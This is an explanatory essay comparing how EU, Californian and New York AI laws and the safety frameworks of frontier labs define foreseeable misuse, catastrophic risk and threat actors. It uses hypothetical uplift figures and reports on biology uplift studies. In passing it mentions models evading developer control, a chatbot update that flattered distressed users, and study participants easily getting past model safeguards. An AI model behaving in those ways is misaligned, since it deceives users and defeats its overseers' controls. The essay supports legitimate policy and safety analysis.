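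Fraud against lenders is reasonably foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the words, since people commit it all the time. But there is a serious argument that the legislators meant something narrower. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) finds that most of the Act concerns product safety, standardisation and consumer protection. In that tradition, a typical misuse is a toddler chewing a remote control, and nobody expects a crowbar maker to design against burglary. The phrase "readily predictable" in recital 65 fits this reading well.

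*Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that legislators saw little point in covering scams, cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons extensively in the AI Act because these were already crimes. It examines nine kinds of malicious use and finds that the Act covers one extensively (state surveillance and oppression), four partly or indirectly, and four hardly at all.

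Article 3(13), however, contains no exception for crime. Teichmann assumes that reasonably foreseeable misuse includes attacks, such as a hacker feeding false data to a system that balances an electricity grid. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use of AI, and relies on providers to limit malicious use by people using AI this way. If crime could never be foreseeable misuse, providers of high-risk systems would have much less of a duty to limit malicious use.

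The best evidence that reasonably foreseeable misuse includes crime comes from the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It adds two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break these prohibitions without intending its system to produce such material. This happens if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse".

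In Article 5, the legislators applied the term to people who deliberately produce illegal material. Recital 12 of the amending law includes "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of a provider's safeguards, so the misuse can involve deliberate attempts to defeat a filter. Article 3 defines its terms for the whole Act, so the same words presumably cover criminals in Article 9 as well.

Most image generators are not high-risk systems, so Article 9 would not have applied to them whatever "misuse" meant. The legislators might therefore have needed a special rule even if foreseeable misuse already included crime.

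After this amendment, it is hard to argue that crime is excluded as a category. Providers can still dispute whether particular crimes count and how much they must do to prevent them. Recital 12 covers circumvention "without significant technical modification", which probably includes a cleverly worded request but not retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Article 9 has no such limit, though Article 9(3) may have a similar effect. In the fraud ring example, the provider could limit queries per account or flag unusual bursts. It could do far less about criminals who stole the software and ran it on their own computers.

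Schuett proposes that the greater a risk's potential impact, the more effort a provider should put into foreseeing it. A provider would then find it extremely difficult to claim credibly that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable. He was writing about the draft law, but his proposal applies equally well to the final version.

The Elcano Royal Institute worries that companies will exploit the vagueness of "reasonably foreseeable". It points to OpenAI's argument in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm was "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use and/or improper use". If the provider of a high-risk system made this argument under the AI Act, only "unforeseeable" would take the use outside the definition in Article 3(13), which is about misuse, unauthorised use and unintended use.

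### As low as reasonably practicable

Teichmann proposes reading the Act's vague terms together with the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, some risks are intolerable and others are too small to need attention. For risks in between, a company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than its reduction in risk justifies.

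For the diagnostic aid, suppose that hiding the marks until the doctor has recorded a reading costs €200,000 and prevents ten missed cancers a year. Over ten years, that is €2,000 for each missed cancer prevented. Suppose also that an eye-tracking system that checks whether doctors really look at the scans costs €50 million and prevents one more missed cancer in those ten years. ALARP would require the first measure and almost certainly not the second.

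The principle therefore gives providers a reason to stop adding precautions, which Article 3(13) does not. It also lets the standard rise over time, because a precaution that is too expensive today may become cheap and normal. But it does not specify when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so a measure that cost €2 million for each cancer prevented might or might not be required.

It is also more lenient than the text of Article 9(5), which requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Eye tracking is technically feasible. Teichmann treats the wording of Article 9(5) as consistent with ALARP. Article 9(3), which covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate, and the call for an "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) lend this reading some support, but a strict regulator could still insist on the literal text.

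Harm to fundamental rights is harder to fit into such a calculation. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for discrimination or loss of privacy, and that the trade-offs require political and ethical judgement. ALARP also does not help anyone decide whether a misuse is foreseeable. Teichmann's test for foreseeability is what a reasonable provider, with a current understanding of human behaviour and the setting, ought to predict. This nearly restates the definition, but it does imply that providers have to study how people will use their systems.

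### When the duties apply

The final amending law keeps the dates from the earlier drafts. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act.

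The duties therefore apply from the earlier date for the CV tool and the credit-scoring system, and usually from the later date for a diagnostic aid that counts as a medical device. The duties for the diagnostic aid may also change before then. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws give equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not also apply.

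Under the amended Article 113, the new prohibitions on sexual images have applied since 2 December 2026, a year before any provider has to evaluate foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

Some high-risk systems may be exempt from Article 9 for much longer. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a CV tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid having to evaluate the tool's foreseeable misuse, though probably not for long if it updates the tool as often as most AI companies do.

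The legislators postponed the duties partly because the harmonised standards were late. These European technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific steps, and a provider who follows them can presume it complies with the law. When the postponement took effect, providers still had no harmonised standard for deciding which misuses to consider. Schuett expected the standards to resemble existing international ones, and thought Guide 51 had inspired the risk management process in Article 9. If the standards' drafters borrow "readily predictable" from that guide, many companies may assess a narrower range of misuse than Article 3(13) covers.

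## Foreseeable catastrophic harm in frontier AI laws

Under Article 3(13) of the AI Act, a provider starts from its product's purpose and considers how people might depart from it. This works poorly for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), which may have no particular purpose. Under laws on frontier models, the developer therefore starts from the harm and considers whether its model could foreseeably contribute to a disaster of a certain size, whoever causes it.

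### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also involve the model doing at least one of the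 following:

- helping somebody, as well as an expert could, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it meets both conditions, the size of the harm and the type of conduct involved. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, presents them as alternatives. On that reading, any expert-level help with a weapon would count as a catastrophic risk, even if the weapon could hurt only a few people.

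The definition applies regardless of the model's purpose. A developer in California can't remove weapons advice from its assessment by excluding it from that purpose, whereas a provider in the EU can sometimes exclude hiring from its assistant's purpose if the exclusion is coherent. Because the definition covers "storage", it also includes people who were never customers, such as thieves who copy a model from the company's servers. "Use" includes use by the developer's own staff, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

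The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", or specify who must be able to foresee the risk. If courts borrowed the objective test from negligence law, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that none of its staff had thought of the danger. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but it could refer to likelihood, severity or both.

Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that somebody will use its model to release a pathogen that kills 20,000 people. It might call that 0.02% chance immaterial if it considers only likelihood, but multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives an expected four deaths a year, which is much harder to dismiss. The legislature's findings mention developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which supports considering severity too.

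Each large developer makes the first judgement about whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds it defines itself. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly and reasonably overlooked a danger would therefore probably not break this rule.

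### What California's definition leaves out

The act's three express exclusions include lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The third exclusion concerns information that is already public in a substantially similar form. For example, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a published description of a toxin. The public source must be something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer can't rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion covers only information, whereas a model that works out why someone's experiment failed gives help that the person might not find in any textbook.

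The definition also requires the harm to arise from a single incident, so separate harms can't be added together. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed sixty people in sixty unrelated conversations, none of those deaths would count towards a catastrophe. The GPT-4o update that flattered distressed users would fall outside the definition for the same reason, and because flattery is not on the list of conduct.

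More strangely, the condition about human supervision seems to exclude some attacks because a human supervises the model closely. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to attack a hospital network, and sixty patients die. If the gang gives the model one instruction and leaves it to work alone, the attack fits the definition. If a gang member reviews and approves every step, a human is meaningfully supervising the model, and the attack seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also evades someone's control. The number of deaths and the developer's contribution could be the same in both cases. With weapons, by contrast, the definition covers the model's assistance however closely a human directs it.

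The definition also does not describe who might misuse a model. It does not distinguish a lone amateur from a state laboratory, although a model that helps the amateur may add nothing to what the laboratory can do. With each new model, a developer must publish the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but does not have to list the misuses it expects.

### New York's change of standard

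New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally did deal with the person who misuses a model. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. If "an intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only when all of these conditions held:

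- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the conduct through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The middle condition combines foreseeability and probability, which the judges in *Dederer* treated separately. The pathogen attack with a 1 in 5,000 chance is foreseeable, since the company has foreseen it and estimated its likelihood, but it is not probable. A developer could therefore have argued that almost any terrorist attack fell outside the law, because very few users of any model are terrorists. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the "probable consequence" standard as narrower than California's.

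Amendments later removed the clause. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating the amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same figures, conduct and exclusions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

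New York thus lowered the number of victims from at least 100 to more than 50, and no longer requires the attacker's conduct to be probable. But it also weakened the obligations and penalties tied to the definition. The original version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version requires them to publish a framework, comply with it and report serious incidents, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The broad definition therefore burdens companies much less than it would if it could still prevent them from releasing a model.

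New York's definition now covers a crime in which somebody builds a weapon with a model's expert-level help, with no special test for the criminal's role. The amended act preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That argument should not help a developer that never published a framework, because the penalty is for the developer's own omission. It could matter more if victims sued under another law, since the act itself gives them no right to sue.

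EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and that large developers must register with the state by 1 January.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker also signed a frontier AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor might notice if a framework left out a foreseeable danger, though a compliance audit need not check for such omissions.

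### How developers identify systemic risks in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models address "systemic risk" and set no minimum number of deaths. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in any of five areas: fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security and society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes companies that build products on a model.

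Here "reasonably foreseeable" describes effects on the public, not human behaviour as in Article 3(13). A developer could in principle establish that an effect is foreseeable without deciding who would cause it.

The Code of Practice turns this definition into a procedure. Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter covers the identification of risks and Measure 2.2 covers scenarios. Applied to a chatbot that many people ask for personal advice, the steps would run roughly as follows:

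1. **List possible risks.** The developer lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, based on the five types of effect in Article 3(65). It has to draw on a set of examples, which range from major accidents to discrimination and the concentration of power. "Public mental health" is one of them, so the danger of a flattering chatbot belongs on this first list. The developer also considers evidence from outside the company and from the use of similar models.
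2. **Examine the nature of each risk.** A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The developer also considers features that make a risk worse, such as speed or irreversibility. Flattery grows more dangerous as a model reaches more people, but weaker models flatter people too. A developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and drop it.
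3. **Examine the sources.** These include what the model can do, how it tends to behave and the circumstances of its release. "Misalignment with human intent" is one of the listed tendencies, and the number of end-users is one of the circumstances. The developer then decides which of the risks on its list are systemic.
4. **Add the specified risks.** Whatever the analysis has shown, the developer adds four risks named in the Code.
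5. **Write scenarios.** The developer describes how each risk on the final list might materialise, in as many scenarios and as much detail as is "appropriate".

The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Because the Code names these risks in advance, developers who follow it cannot argue that they were unforeseeable. The gang's attack on the hospital network would fall under cyberattacks if it were sophisticated enough, whether or not a human approved each step.

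The flattering chatbot would probably not count as harmful manipulation under the Code, which describes this risk as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's update weakened people's judgement by accident and one conversation at a time.

The Code places more emphasis on the people using a model than the American laws do. Appendix 1.3.3 lists "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model" among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also lists "inappropriate use", such as using a model for tasks beyond its capabilities. This is close to misuse in Guide 51's sense, which does not imply blame.

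The Code does not specify how many potential attackers would make a risk systemic, or how precisely a scenario must describe them. Under the Code, a developer could describe the attacker only as "a malicious actor." Such a vague description can weaken the later tests, in which the developer has to be as skilled at getting the most out of the model as the misusers in its scenarios.

One of the Code's recitals also calls for developers to extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Developers must estimate in their frameworks when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. A developer that follows the Code would therefore find it awkward to call a new capability a complete surprise if its own framework had predicted when it would arrive.

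The main differences between the three laws are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death, serious injury or property loss through weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or evasion of control | The same | Negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with four risks always included |
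| Size | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | The same | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale |
| Whose foresight counts | Not stated, though the developer sets its own capability thresholds | The same | The developer's, through a set procedure, except for the four risks that the drafters chose |
| Whether users are described | No | No, since the amendment removed the clause on intervening human actors | Partly, as possible sources of risk |

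### OpenAI's single framework for two laws

A company that sells its models in California and Europe may prefer to write one document for both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

In its introduction, OpenAI refers to catastrophic risks as California defines them. But its definition of systemic risk a few pages later covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including cases in which a model plays a material part in one incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses. California's figure of 50 people also includes people who are seriously injured, whom OpenAI's restatement leaves out.

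If an attacker with expert-level help from a model released a chemical agent that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300, the harm would easily pass California's threshold but would not reach OpenAI's figure for fatalities. Such a case is plausible because chemical agents can injure many more people than they kill.

The omission may make little practical difference. OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so they are examples of severe harm, not a minimum, and 300 serious injuries would surely count as severe. The company's duties under the act also depend on the statutory definition, not its own document. But staff may still treat the figures as a threshold when they decide which scenarios to write.

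In other respects, OpenAI's definition is broader than California's. It takes its description of cyber risk almost word for word from the Code, so it covers attacks that humans direct. It also includes harmful manipulation, which California's does not mention. OpenAI's loss-of-control category combines the Code's language on shutting down a model with California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own.

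OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in much less detail than the other three categories. It calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk levels for this category, whereas it sets three for each of the others. It argues that monitoring after release often deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. That is a reasonable argument about tactics, since a single persuasive message reveals little about a campaign. However, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable risk levels for all four specified risks, and lets developers use other criteria only for risks outside those four. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain such levels, but the public summary does not.

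## The attackers that lab safety frameworks assume

California and New York say what counts as a catastrophe but not who might cause it, and a developer following the Code of Practice could identify the attacker only as "a malicious actor". Testers need to know whether to picture a chemistry student or a government laboratory. Developers decide this in their safety frameworks, which define foreseeable misuse in terms of a threat actor, meaning a person or group with a certain level of skill, certain resources and other tools, who wants to cause harm on a certain scale.

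Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is unusually explicit in tying its capability thresholds to foreseeability. Google analyses "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm" and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need for each path. It therefore sets no threshold for paths that it considers minor or has not thought of.

### What each company wrote

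The companies' definitions are easiest to compare for chemical and biological weapons, where all of them describe an attacker.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". "Counterfactual" assistance is help that people could not have got with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI is concerned with events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

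When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer document repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of a novice word for word.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two kinds of attacker. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. For new weapons capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, it imagines a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred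 world-leading specialists.

Anthropic gives an example of what "otherwise" means in a footnote: a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It attaches this footnote only to the well-resourced team and gives no baseline for people with basic backgrounds.

Google's framework assumes that attackers are "low to medium resourced actors". A model reaches a threshold if it gives them enough uplift, or additional ability, to increase the expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't define these actors in the framework's glossary or state how many deaths would count as severe. In April 2026 it added a lower threshold for the same actors, which covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

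Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers the widest range of attackers. It assumes that small cells of people with low or moderate skill might obtain known weapons of medium impact, that well-resourced groups of highly skilled people might produce known weapons of high impact, and that groups with extensive resources might develop new ones. Meta says it considered both state and non-state actors, but it doesn't specify how much training makes somebody "moderately" skilled.

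| | Attacker | Baseline | Help the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist |
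| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Several, from small low-skilled cells to groups with extensive resources | No general-purpose AI when Meta selects outcomes, though control groups in its studies may use existing AI | "Substantially contribute" |

### Who falls between the definitions

Small differences in wording change who the assessment covers. OpenAI's novice has a *relevant* background, which suggests some training in biology or chemistry. Anthropic's example is someone with any science or engineering degree, so a software engineer who last studied biology at school would count. A company that tested only biology graduates would learn little about the software engineer, who knows less biology and might gain much more from the model.

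Google describes its attackers by their resources and OpenAI describes its novices by their skill, so the two definitions can cover different people, including dangerous ones. If "resourced" refers to money and equipment, Google's definition includes an expert biologist working alone with little of either, who is not a novice. OpenAI's includes a wealthy cult whose members have only a little training, which Google's may exclude. Both definitions probably cover the attacker most people have in mind, someone with neither much money nor much training.

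OpenAI's tiers also have a gap. Its governance framework places a model that gives minor uplift or "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier for these weapons. The middle tier covers help to novices with known threats, and the top tier, for human attackers, covers help to experts with new threats. A model that helps an expert with a known threat therefore seems to belong in the lowest tier. Yet if the model cut two years of work to two months, an expert might start a project they might otherwise never have attempted. The low placement is still understandable, since some experts might have succeeded without the model. Meta covers this case by including highly skilled groups and known high-impact weapons.

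For cyberattacks, companies say less about the attacker. Google's threshold is sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks, whoever the attacker is. OpenAI's governance framework refers to "small organizations" that could scale up their operations. Meta mostly describes the target and the saving in cost or time, though one of its scenarios involves large-scale scams like those run by criminal scam centres. Skill may be a less useful way to describe cyberattackers, because a criminal group can rent or buy tools that other people made.

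The attacker a developer assumes affects its security as well as its testing. Google recommends a moderately high level of protection for the weights of a model that reaches its weapons threshold. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. One of Google's reasons is that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Even if that is true, a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, and a student could then download them and use the model in an attack. Google acknowledges that a leak could be "highly damaging".

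Employees could also be attackers. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are adequate against insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, but only once models can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the American government's standards agency, NIST, gives the broadest account of attackers in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines. The draft covers deliberate misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Under these guidelines, a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate is a threat actor. The companies' frameworks do not cover that teenager because they deal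 only with the most severe risks, and a definition of "novice" that requires a technical background would exclude most such users anyway.

### How each choice moves the threshold

A hypothetical study can show how much depends on these choices. Suppose a company recruits biology and engineering graduates, gives different groups different tools, and asks them all to complete a harmless laboratory exercise that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The percentages are the shares of people who succeed.

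| Tools | Biology graduates | Engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 2% |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 14% | 8% |
| Other companies' current models | 22% | 16% |
| The new model | 24% | 20% |

Suppose also that the company considers help "meaningful" if it at least triples the success rate. None of the four companies attaches such a number to "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially" in its definitions, so this threshold is invented too.

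If the company's baseline is engineering graduates using the tools of 2021, the new model raises their success rate from 2% to 20%, a factor of 10, which crosses the threshold. The factor falls to 2.5 if the graduates in the baseline use the best models of 2023, and to 1.25 if they use other companies' current models, so neither comparison crosses it. For biology graduates, the factor is only 2.4 even against the tools of 2021. Only one of the six possible comparisons would trigger stronger safeguards, although the new model performs identically in all of them.

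The result also depends on whether the company compares success rates by ratio or by difference. If the threshold were at least ten additional successes per hundred people, the model would cross it for both engineers and biologists against the 2021 and 2023 baselines, but for neither group against other companies' current models.

The great advantage of a fixed baseline year is that it captures the cumulative effect of small increases. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by half compared with the model before it. A company that always compares its new model with the latest one on the market will never see the tripling that would cross the threshold. But after six releases the rate will have risen by a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11.4, which would take it from 2% to about 23%. With a 2021 baseline, the company would have seen the threshold crossed at the third release, when the factor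 reached about 3.4.

The disadvantage of a fixed year is that a company running a study in 2026 can't easily give participants the internet of 2021, since search engines now answer questions with AI and people have learned new habits. OpenAI also specifies unlimited access to the older tools, which is more than many real novices would have. This makes the comparison group stronger and the measured uplift smaller.

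There is also a reasonable case for comparing a model with its current rivals, because holding it back may prevent very little harm if a rival already offers the same dangerous help to anyone who asks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute takes a related approach by limiting its guidelines to marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk a model introduces. It points out that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model.

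Google uses both comparisons, but at different stages. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, so risk that builds up in small steps from model to model still counts. When it decides whether to release the model, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

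This reasoning is sensible for one release, but it becomes worrying if every company uses it, because the least careful company then sets the standard for the others. A second source of dangerous help also matters more than the argument suggests, because a government that persuaded the first company to fix its model would still have to deal with the second. California's legislators avoided part of this problem by not letting developers treat a rival chatbot's answers as public information.

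Meta's two baselines are harder to reconcile. To be in scope, an outcome must be "net new", meaning that attackers could not already achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. But Meta also uses uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, and its definition lets the control group use existing AI models. In the invented example, the engineers' uplift is a factor of 10 against the first baseline and 1.25 against the second. An outcome could therefore be in scope because AI makes it possible, while a study shows little uplift because the control group has AI too. Meta also uses other kinds of evidence, so it need not rely on that study alone.

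### Meta's move from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Companies must also decide how much the model has to contribute to the harm. In its change log, Meta reports that the 2026 framework replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for its high and critical thresholds. A model uniquely enables an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor", and substantially contributes to it if it is "a material factor".

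In the example of the engineers, two in a hundred succeed with the tools of 2021, and twenty succeed with the new model. The model is not essential, since a few people succeed without it, so a company could argue that it does not uniquely enable anything. But eighteen of the twenty successes would not have happened without the model, so it is surely a material factor. The old standard was therefore much easier for a company to meet if it wanted to release a model. Almost any attack also requires materials, money and patience, so it is rarely possible to show that one tool was indispensable.

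Meta relaxed the consequences at the same time. The instruction for a model at the high threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the one for a model at the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". More models should reach the thresholds under the new wording, but Meta can now release a model that reaches one if it can show that its safeguards bring the risk back down to moderate.

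This change makes the framework stricter overall if the safeguards work, because Meta has to examine and protect models that it might previously have passed. But if attackers can get around the safeguards, Meta has replaced a firm rule with a judgement about its own product. The older phrase remains in one place. A model still counts as critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk given how it plans to release the model.

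### A safety case that starts with novices

The rest of a company's argument for releasing a model may depend on which attacker it assumes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, an imaginary developer tries to show that safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low.

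The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer states that the assistant poses a serious misuse risk only through novices who follow one particular pathway to harm.
2. Red teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort a person needs to get past them.
3. The developer puts this estimate into a quantitative model, which predicts how many would-be attackers the extra effort will discourage or stop.
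4. If the predicted risk is low enough, the developer releases the assistant. Afterwards it keeps updating the estimate, so that it can respond if somebody finds an easier way around the safeguards.

The last three steps are about measurement, and a developer can improve them with better red teaming or more data. The opening premise is a judgement about foreseeability. It depends on whether the developer has considered every other kind of attacker and pathway and has good reason to set them aside. Tests can support part of this judgement, for example by showing that the assistant is useless for some other type of attack, but they can't cover pathways that nobody has thought of.

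Suppose the developer accepts up to 100 expected deaths a year (an invented figure). It expects novices on the pathway to cause 500 deaths a year without safeguards and 60 with them, so the assistant passes. Now suppose that small groups of trained people could also misuse the assistant, causing 50 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 45 with them. The true total with safeguards is 105, so the assistant should have failed.

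In this example, the red teamers correctly estimated the effort a novice needs, and the model correctly predicted how novices would respond to it. But neither the estimate nor the prediction covered the people who caused almost half of the harm. The problem would persist after release, because a developer who watches for novices on one pathway may not recognise a trained group on another.

The example simplifies things to show how the parts fit together, but any safety case can have this flaw, because it needs a list of dangers and the list may be incomplete. Meta admits that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". Stating the premise openly is better than leaving it implicit, because a biologist or police officer who reads it can object that the developer has forgotten somebody. A developer could also reserve part of its acceptable risk for dangers it has missed.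 If the developer in the example had set aside 40 of its 100 acceptable expected deaths, the novices' 60 would have just fitted, and the margin would have covered 40 of the 45 additional deaths.

### Testing with real people

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps novices is a human uplift study with novice participants. Researchers give one group access to AI models and another group only the comparison tools, then compare how well the groups do. Two such studies from 2026 reached very different results.

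*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks represented a complex virology workflow. Some novices could use large language models, and the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the group without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

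The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A statistical model pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study gives good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The result for the whole workflow is especially uncertain, because the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other.

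*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Results from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

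The obvious explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge, and a chatbot can supply only the knowledge. The first study may therefore reassure a company that assumes an attacker who has to succeed in a laboratory, but the second is more relevant if the assumed attacker already has laboratory skills and lacks only specialist knowledge. The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old, so its result may not hold for those of late 2026.

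In both studies, the comparison group could use today's internet but not AI models. This is close to Google's baseline, and closer to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 than to a comparison with rival models. Neither study can show how a model would perform against the standard that Anthropic applies to well-resourced teams.

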